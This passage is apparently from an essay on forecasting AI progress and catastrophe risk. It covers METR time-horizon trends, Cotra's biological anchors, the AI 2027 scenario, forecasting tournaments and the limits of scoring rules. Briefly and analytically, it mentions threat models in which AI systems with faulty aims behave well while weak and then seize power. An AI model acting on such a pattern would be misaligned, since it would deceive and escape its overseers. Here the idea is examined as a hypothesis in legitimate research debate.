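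Anyone who applies the formula to AI should first check what the estimate already includes. Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise reflects his doubts about whether the theory behind it is right, so a further deduction for those doubts would count them twice. The survival-story model is easier to correct, because there we can say what would happen if one of its assumptions failed. Consider the optimist who gives each story a 90% chance and arrives at 0.01%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she has overlooked a common weakness, which makes all four stories succeed or fail together. In that case they would all fail with a probability of 10%, and her overall estimate should be

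0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.0%.

Her probability of destruction is now about 100 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that her model is wrong. If the pessimist makes the same correction, the four stories have a 90% probability of failing together if his model is wrong, and his estimate rises only from 66% to 68%.

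## Have simple extrapolations or detailed models forecast AI progress better?

Researchers have now measured some of the things that forecasters predicted about AI, such as test scores and the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. These predictions let us partly compare simple extrapolations with detailed models, but nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will be able to do every job a person can do.

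### Repeating the latest value or the latest trend

In the flu study, the recency rule predicted that this week's figure would equal last week's. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, added a trend-recency rule, which predicts that the latest change will repeat. Both rules are special cases of

forecast = latest value + a × (latest value − previous value).

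The recency rule sets *a* to 0 and the trend-recency rule sets it to 1. Suppose flu's share of doctor visits rose from 2% to 3% in a week. The first rule predicts 3% for the next week and the second predicts 4%. A forecaster who expects the trend to weaken might set *a* to 0.5 and predict 3.5%.

The value of a made little difference for flu. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the average error stayed between 0.172 and 0.198 percentage points. They also cite a comparison from Austria, where a rule based on the steepest recent trend predicted COVID-19 cases better than the government's expert team.

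The choice matters much more for a quantity that keeps growing. If it goes from 10 to 20 and then to 40, the recency rule predicts 20 for the third value and the trend-recency rule predicts 30. Applying the trend-recency rule to the logarithms gives 40, because this assumes the quantity will grow by the same factor again.

### METR's time horizon as a trend rule

METR, a non-profit organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a quantity that has grown in roughly this way. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do many of them, records how long they take, and has each AI system attempt each task several times. It then fits the curve

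chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. For example, a system with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. The horizon describes how long the task would take a person, and the system itself usually works several times faster.

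According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196.5 days on average from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time was 130.8 days for models released since 2023 and 88.6 days for those released since 2024. A forecaster can extend the trend by d days by multiplying the latest horizon by 2^(d/D), where D is the doubling time in days.

This is close to the trend-recency rule on a logarithmic scale, except that METR fits its line to many models and the rule uses only the last two values. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* justifies using an exponential curve by explaining that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A more complex S-shaped curve would also require an estimate of the level at which growth stops, and until growth had begun to slow, small changes in the data would produce very different estimates.

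We can test the rule on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR put its horizon at 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later. The table shows what different rules would have predicted for Opus 4.6 and for the end of 2026.

| Rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Trend since 2019 | 6.9 hours | 22 hours |
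| Growth rate from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.0 hours | 24 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 7.9 hours | 45 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 9.4 hours | 124 hours |

METR's later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes, so every rule's forecast was too low. The comparison is inexact because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 320-minute starting value dates from before the correction and the 12-hour figure from after it. A lower starting value would have lowered all the forecasts, so the correction doesn't explain why they fell short.

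Which trend forecast better might depend on how the time horizon is measured. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of only 7 hours and 11 minutes when publicly available tasks are excluded. The difference from the estimate with all tasks comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks at which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the result just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. But on the private tasks alone, the trend since 2019 would have given a nearly correct forecast, and the trend since 2024 would have given one that was too high.

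The fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model's results improve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on these easy tasks had flattened the original curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

The human times are uncertain as well. When METR published its January table, it had timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the other 26. It later calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Correcting for this might reduce the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

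*WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of tasks from METR's and found that horizons doubled every 4.8 months, close to METR's rate since 2023. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, 38 hours, differed more from METR's. The growth rate therefore seems to depend less on the choice of tasks than the horizon itself does.

In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The forecasts from the rules in the table differ most for the end of 2026. All but the no-change rule predict a horizon above 16 hours by then, so METR will need longer tasks to find out which rule was closest.

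### Which trend should a forecaster extend?

The doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019, and people explain the difference in two ways. Growth may be speeding up continuously, in which case extrapolating even the recent trend will underestimate future growth. Or AI developers may have found a new source of improvement that will boost growth temporarily.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* takes the second view. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Once this spending makes up a sizeable share of their computing budget, it can no longer grow so much faster than the rest. The post therefore predicts that growth in time horizons will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

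In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, describes her January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth might have become faster, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be above about 40 hours.

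A few weeks later, METR published an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she decided that her guess of 24 hours was much too low. She didn't take METR's estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and ten months of the year remained. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

Other forecasters were surprised in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the leading models of late 2025 were better than its writer had expected, and that later models beat his expectations again. These reports add little independent evidence for a faster trend, because everyone was reacting to the same few models.

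### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built one of the most detailed models of AI timelines. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and when someone could afford it.

Since nobody knew how much computation was necessary, she used several comparisons with biology. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs in the roughly 10⁹ seconds (32 years) it takes to become a skilled adult, which is about 10²⁴ operations, assuming 10¹⁵ per second. Her highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. For the anchors in between, she estimated how much data a neural network the size of a brain would need. She weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices,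 better algorithms and spending. Her median date was around 2050.

A simplified version shows how the date depends on these inputs. Suppose the largest affordable training run uses 10²⁴ operations and a transformative system needs 10³⁰. Developers would have to increase computation a millionfold, which takes 20 doublings. If they double their effective computation every year, they will reach the requirement in 20 years. Doubling it every six months would shorten that to 10 years, while a requirement of 10³⁶ would lengthen it to 40 years with yearly doubling.

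Yudkowsky criticized the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain needs does very little to help estimate how much an AI system needs. He also expected researchers to invent methods that would make the estimates for existing neural networks irrelevant. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

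The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting that developers would make great progress by training larger models with more computation, and says that events have mostly favoured her assumptions over those of her critics. But it no longer finds her date in the 2050s plausible, and says that most forecasts now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. People now consider her date less likely, though it has not yet been proved wrong.

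One of her inputs clearly made the date too late. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, later estimated that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 180.

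Yudkowsky was therefore right to distrust Cotra's date, but so far not for the reason he stressed most. The best systems are still large neural networks, as her model assumed, rather than products of an entirely different method. He also gave no date of his own to compare with hers. Because Cotra wrote down each assumption, later researchers could find out which ones were wrong, as the rationalists would expect from an explicit model.

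### AI 2027 and accelerating growth

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write it. The group also published a model of when AI could do all the work of the best programmers at an AI company. In one version, the group started with METR's time horizon, chose the horizon AI would need to do this work, and calculated when AI would reach it.

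In some of the model's simulations, growth got faster over time, because each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together with it take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. A system would have an infinite horizon on METR's scale if it could do everything a person can do, however long the person would take.

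A pseudonymous physicist called titotal criticized the model in June 2025. He thought the group had too little evidence for accelerating growth, and objected that an accelerating curve reaches its goal at almost the same time wherever it starts. Suppose the goal is a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With accelerating growth, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches the goal after 28 months, and one that starts at one second, 900 times less, reaches it after 39 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the two answers would be 42 and 86 months. The date in the accelerating version therefore depends mostly on the assumed speed-up and very little on the present ability of AI.

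In their reply, the modellers accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the idea of acceleration, arguing that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Cotra later made a related argument that a large team can split a year-long project into many shorter pieces, while several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects, with some copies acting as managers and others doing the pieces. She doubted that this would fully work, because splitting up a project well can take months and requires someone to understand the whole.

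In early 2026 the group checked its scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario would take about a year and a half. One reader noted that the group could grade its predictions about test scores and revenue, but not its claims about whether AI systems shared human aims.

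AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the group's dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They define automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their reasons included METR's new tasks, the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models, and a shorter present doubling time for METR's horizon, which Kokotajlo revised from 5.5 months to 4.

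This one change can account for much of the revision. If a forecaster expects ten more doublings at a steady rate, reducing the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings the date forward by 15 months, and Kokotajlo's date moved by about 18 months. The detailed model uses METR's trend as an input, and errors in the trend carry over into its forecast, so it is not a true rival to the trend.

### Forecasts by experts and crowds

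People can also forecast without a formal rule or model. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), subject experts and superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, predicted the best AI scores by mid-2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts gave a 21% probability to a result at least as good as the one AI systems achieved in mathematics, 25% in general knowledge and 44% in reading. The superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%, respectively.

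The experts and superforecasters were further off about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. AI systems performed at the level of a gold medal in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so their squared errors were 0.84 and 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have had a squared error of 0.25.

Knowing more about AI evidently helped a little, but both groups expected too little progress. A single surprise would not prove this, since events with a probability of 9% should happen 9% of the time. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they are not independent, because the same improvements in AI raised all the scores.

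Cotra also made ten predictions about particular AI achievements in 2026, giving five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them in mid-August with help from two AI models. Of the easier five, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably produced a simple story game of the required length. It was not clear that they had organized a child's birthday party or made a coherent four-minute film. She counted one of the harder five, a publishable mathematical paper, as met in spirit because AI systems had proved new results, even if they could not yet explain them well. Nobody had seen an AI system plan a wedding, which was another of the harder five.

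Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This roughly matches the tally, since her probabilities implied that five of the ten would happen by the end of the year, and about four had happened when 60% of the period had passed. But with only ten predictions, one disputed case can change the result. If she doesn't count the mathematical paper, AI is on schedule. She also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI than most real work.

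Some forecasts have erred in the other direction. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI", a system that can pass a short list of varied tests, moved to about 2026 during the excitement of 2023 and has since moved later. Some of this delay was to be expected, because a forecaster's median can move later even when her opinion of AI stays the same. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of success each year, her median is always 6.6 years away, so it moves one year later for every year without success. The crowd made a measurable mistake only if it gave too much probability to the years that have already passed.

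### Does the record favour simplicity or recency?

The no-change rule has forecast AI progress poorly. Every growth-based rule in the table came closer to Claude Opus 4.6's result, and even the low result from the private tasks was above the previous model's 5.3 hours. A forecaster who wants a simple rule should use one that follows a trend.

The case for using the most recent trend is weaker. The trend since 2024 came closest to METR's main result, but it was well above the result on private tasks, for which the two slowest growth rates in the table were nearly right. Castle's warning about the flu rule also applies here, since a forecaster who relies on the latest data adapts quickly but also reacts to errors in the data. METR's confidence interval for the horizon of GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, runs from 117 to 480 minutes. With METR's central estimate of 214 minutes,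 the doubling time from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 was 188 days, but it was 75 days if GPT-5's true horizon was 117 minutes, and the horizon shrank between the two models if it was 480.

Simple methods have no clear advantage in forecasting AI progress either. Cotra's detailed model put its date too late, the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, and METR's simple trend predicted too little for Claude Opus 4.6. These forecasts were made in different years about different things, so we can't rank the methods by comparing their errors. A fair test would need many cases in which forecasters used a simple rule and a detailed model on the same day to predict the same measurement. The portfolio researchers could repeat their comparison for hundreds of months, but AI has had only a few leading models a year.

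The record doesn't show that simplicity or recency makes forecasts more accurate, but it is strong evidence against assuming no change. It also gives forecasters good reason to use a wide range of growth rates.

Even a forecaster who knew how fast AI's time horizon is doubling would still have to decide which horizon corresponds to the capability in question. Starting from 12 hours, AI needs 3.8 doublings to reach tasks that take a month of work (167 hours) and 7.4 to reach tasks that take a year (2,000 hours). At 89 days per doubling, this takes 11 or 22 months. At 196.5 days, it takes about 2 or 4 years. Choosing between a month and a year changes the date by about as much as choosing between the fastest and the slowest trend. Extending the curve doesn't help her choose the horizon, because that depends on what she thinks a job requires.

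### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer bases his own expectations for AI on what he calls the stable-world principle. In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about his 2022 book, he said that algorithms do much better than people at well-defined tasks that don't change unexpectedly, such as chess, Go and routine industrial work. He thinks they do badly when conditions are unstable, as in forecasting or anything that depends on how people behave. His examples included the flu, the coronavirus and whether a defendant will reoffend. The notes to a later interview, El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, give the same view of large language models and describe claims that general AI is near as marketing hype.

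He made a more cautious claim in his work with Katsikopoulos and colleagues. They wrote that more data and complexity may improve forecasts in a stable world, but not necessarily in an unstable one, and that researchers should find out which kind of model works where. Under this claim, a complex system could succeed in some unstable situations, whereas under the claim in the interview it would generally do badly.

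Forecasting contests test the stronger version. Entrants in the Metaculus Cup predict many kinds of events over about four months. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the cup for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. The questions included whether a US state or an EU country would restrict data centre construction, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread, and how much oil would cost. Most of the questions involved human behaviour.

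One win is weak evidence of skill. If half the serious entrants were AI systems and all had equal ability, an AI system would win half the time. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results to exhibition matches.

A more careful comparison from earlier in the year had a similar result. Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answer the same 99 questions between January and April 2026. A score of zero meant that the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score meant that the professionals were better. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the AI team had scored −20. But nine of the ten professionals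 still did better individually than any single AI system. In July, FRI found that the best systems had matched superforecasters on FRI's own questions.

These results count against Gigerenzer's claim that algorithms are bad at predicting human affairs. He would expect skilled people to do better in such situations, but the AI systems were about as accurate. His claim could still hold for longer forecasts, such as those of AI timelines, which usually cover several years. The cup covers only four months, and the Hindustan Times article quotes a forecaster who thinks people still have an advantage over several years, although nobody has tested this rigorously.

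The contests also do not show that complex methods beat simple ones under uncertainty, because the entrants were not competing against a set of fixed rules. In its instructions, Metaculus reminds its own AI systems that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. This is a version of the recency rule, and it might account for some of an AI system's accuracy.

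Another limit is in forecasting the effects of a decision, such as how a ban on some kind of AI research would affect the rate of progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, FRI found that earlier AI systems were much worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. FRI researchers think newer systems have improved but are still behind the best human forecasters.

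Gigerenzer also predicted, with no time limit, that a deep neural network will "never turn itself into a super intelligence". His reason was that such a network is basically a sophisticated form of regression, the statistical method of fitting a curve to data. He compared it to a car, which is still a car even if it has millions of horsepower.

The Metaculus Cup weakens the argument behind this prediction but doesn't refute the prediction itself, because winning a forecasting contest is far from superintelligence. The winning systems were built on large language models, which are neural networks of the kind Gigerenzer described, and they could handle questions that he had expected such methods to handle badly. "Regression" describes how developers fit these networks to data, not how well the fitted networks can perform. To support "never", he would need to identify an ability that superintelligence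 requires and that no fitted network could have, and the comparison with a car doesn't identify one.

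## Can probabilities of AI catastrophe be checked?

A forecast of human extinction by 2100 can never be checked as clearly as a forecast of a test score, whose result is known within months. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and if it doesn't, the outcome will hardly distinguish a low forecast from a high one. A 0.1% chance of extinction implies a 99.9% chance of survival, and a 25% chance implies 75%, so survival is only about 1.3 times as probable under the lower forecast. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect checks. They have tested whether informed people's forecasts converge after a long discussion, and whether people who forecast near-term events well agree about the risk of extinction.

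### How far apart the estimates are

FRI's 2022 tournament was mainly about threats to humanity, and its participants underestimated progress on AI tests. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and writing explanations meant to improve one another's forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

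The experts also disagreed among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or higher, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or lower. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or lower.

FRI paid participants for persuading others, but Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because forecasts about such distant events carried little risk of embarrassment. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding is weak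 evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years.

Some readers thought the participants had not talked for long enough, so FRI held a second exercise in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise, and the typical member of the concerned group spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view.

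The exercise defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10% chance by 2100 and the median member of the concerned group gave it 25%. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six members of the concerned group had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

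FRI chose the two groups for their disagreement, so the 250-fold gap at the start doesn't measure expert opinion. By the end, the most worried sceptic gave a probability of 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, adds that part of such a gap may come from people using "probability" to mean different things. But in a final survey, members of each group could list the other group's best arguments about as well as that group could, so misunderstanding each other's arguments doesn't explain their disagreement.

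The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more closely on some other questions than in their headline forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad at 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. But the sceptics expected the danger much later. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

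Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. Both groups were generalizing from past cases, but they had no agreed way of deciding which cases were relevant.

### Past cases, theory and judgment

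Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are unfit for public policy because they lack a suitable reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city. Choosing that class still takes judgment, but a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. The choice matters more for political events. In 2015, people estimating whether Greece would leave the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to judge whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

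A forecaster without past cases could still derive a probability from an accepted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor find no such theory for AI. Comparisons between computers and the brain rest on much weaker assumptions than orbital mechanics does. Even a correct comparison would predict only when a system would become capable, not whether people could control it.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants had written and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI system cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold. They also cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same number may deserve different responses if one has better evidence or a narrower range of reasonable opinion. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have weak evidence and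 a wide range of reasonable opinion.

They suspect that the estimates are too high as well as unreliable, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Nuño, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes a similar selection effect on arguments. A small, clever community has spent years working out the case for danger, while people who find it absurd when they first hear it work on other things. A newcomer who compares the published arguments will therefore find the worried side better prepared, whether or not it is right. Nuño thinks that probabilities of 70% or 80% are probably wrong, but his own is around 10%, about 26 times the median superforecaster's.

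This is a reason to give less weight to how one-sided the debate looks. But nobody can use it to work out how much to lower an estimate, because the undeveloped arguments might have been good or bad.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to policy. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, and they don't object to companies or scholars doing so. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by forbidding developers to publish their models, owes those people a reason they could accept, and that "an expert feels it is 10%" is not such a reason. One of their readers replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Their essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and nobody has a reference class for that either. Narayanan and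 Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because of a principle about liberty. Someone who cares more about avoiding irreversible losses could put the burden on developers without making a statistical mistake.

### Why a good score can hide a hundredfold exaggeration

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might still ask for trust because her other forecasts have been accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's most original objection is that the usual accuracy scores barely change when forecasters misjudge the probability of rare events.

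Let p be the true chance of an event and q the forecast. The Brier score is the squared error, and its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecast's expected Brier score has two parts. The first reflects chance in the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is a penalty for error, equal to the square of the difference between the forecast and the true chance. If the true chance is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds 0.0099², or about 0.0001, to her score. If she says that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, it adds 0.01, about a hundred times as much. A forecaster who is slightly better than her rivals on everyday questions can therefore exaggerate every remote danger a hundredfold and still get a better overall score.

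Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the exact chance of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, each would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the number is about a hundred million. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration can't be detected empirically.

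The figures are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on everything with a true chance above 1%, and that luck would cancel out. By the same kind of calculation, roughly 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either score, or roughly 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%. The whole tournament had only 172 questions, but researchers could collect 1,000. Exaggerated probabilities for rare events are therefore detectable in principle, but only for rare events that together happen often enough to count.

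The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of her range, though they say in a note that she should report the average. If she thinks the real chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the average is 3.4%, far above her middle value of 0.1%. A person deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the same average, even if it looks exaggerated, because her expected loss depends on it.

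Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts. In a test on the effects of COVID-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It works if thinking harder brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Now that FRI has published the medians, Narayanan and Kapoor expect future participants to start from them. The estimates might then converge without becoming more accurate.

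### Does skill on near questions carry over?

Knight suggested pooling a person's judgments into one record. If we do so, it doesn't matter that extinction is unlike an election, provided the forecaster has done well on many questions that were also unlike each other. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we wouldn't believe someone with a superb record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

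By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on them with their views on extinction. The correlations were all close to zero. People who had forecast the near future well were about as worried as the rest, so neither the more worried nor the less worried participants can cite a better forecasting record to support their view.

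Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI tests but did worse on green technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and a true figure of $7.50. Experts may just expect more from technology in general, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. That possibility weakens the case for trusting them more about extinction because of their AI forecasts, or for raising everyone's estimates because AI has moved faster than expected.

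Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Gigerenzer would expect this kind of result, but many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on such questions.

The long time span also makes these probabilities hard to check. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that questions in the earlier competition where superforecasters showed their skill stayed open for an average of 214 days. In another study, experts forecasting up to 25 years ahead were more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past rates on at least some kinds of question, but they were much less accurate than they had been over two years, and nobody has measured forecasting accuracy over 75 years.

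A forecast of catastrophe also includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, which is why three members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts when politicians took notice. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers argued that prevention can't be separated out for AI as it can for an asteroid. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it, but a company that wants to sell an AI system has to make it controllable anyway, and nobody can say where ordinary product development ends and prevention begins. If a high estimate frightens people into acting and the catastrophe never comes, the outcome won't show whether the estimate was wrong when the forecaster made it.

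### When the evidence fits both sides

Bayesians usually expect evidence to correct a bad prior eventually. By the odds rule in the example of Anna and Ben, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a credence of 25% to 40%, because the odds go from 1:3 to 2:3. The same evidence raises a credence of 0.1% only to 0.2%. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a combined ratio of 333 to reach 25%, or eight or nine independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 each.

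That much evidence is possible, but it may not be arriving, and without it even a perfect Bayesian with unlimited computing power would be left with her prior. For example, one theory is that AI systems with faulty aims behave well while they are weak and seize power once they are strong. Another is that companies and governments will keep finding and correcting faults as they appear. Both theories predict more capable systems, occasional faults, repairs, and no catastrophe so far. When they predict an observation equally well, its likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody's credence should change. If the first theory gives a 1% chance of catastrophe this year, a year without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and lowers a 25% credence in that theory to 24.8%.

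There is also no neutral prior. One proposal is to favour theories with shorter exact descriptions, halving a theory's prior for every extra binary digit its description needs. But the length of a description depends on the language used. A theory about hidden aims is short in a language that already has a word for them. It is long in a language built to describe markets and institutions, which makes the opposite theory short. A difference of eight or nine digits is enough to produce the factor of 333 between the two groups.

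Some observations affect both theories, but sometimes in opposite directions, as with the repaired fault that Anna and Ben heard about. If an AI system finds thousands of security holes, one person will think of the attackers who could exploit them and another of the engineers who can now close them. When some events widen the gap between two people's probabilities and others narrow it, the gap fluctuates instead of closing.

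The event is also hard to define. FRI's definition requires a collapse to last a million years, and other definitions refer to a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could confirm either by observation, because humanity might still recover later. If two people replace "permanent" with different practical tests, they will be estimating the probabilities of slightly different events.

A defender of explicit probabilities can reply that we have plenty of evidence about the mechanisms. People who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about how algorithms learn, how companies compete and how governments react, and we can study all of that now. On this view, someone patient enough to follow up every such dispute would eventually find out which side understood the world better. But today's evidence can test only some parts of each side's theory. Two people might agree on all of those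 parts and still disagree about what a much more capable system would do.

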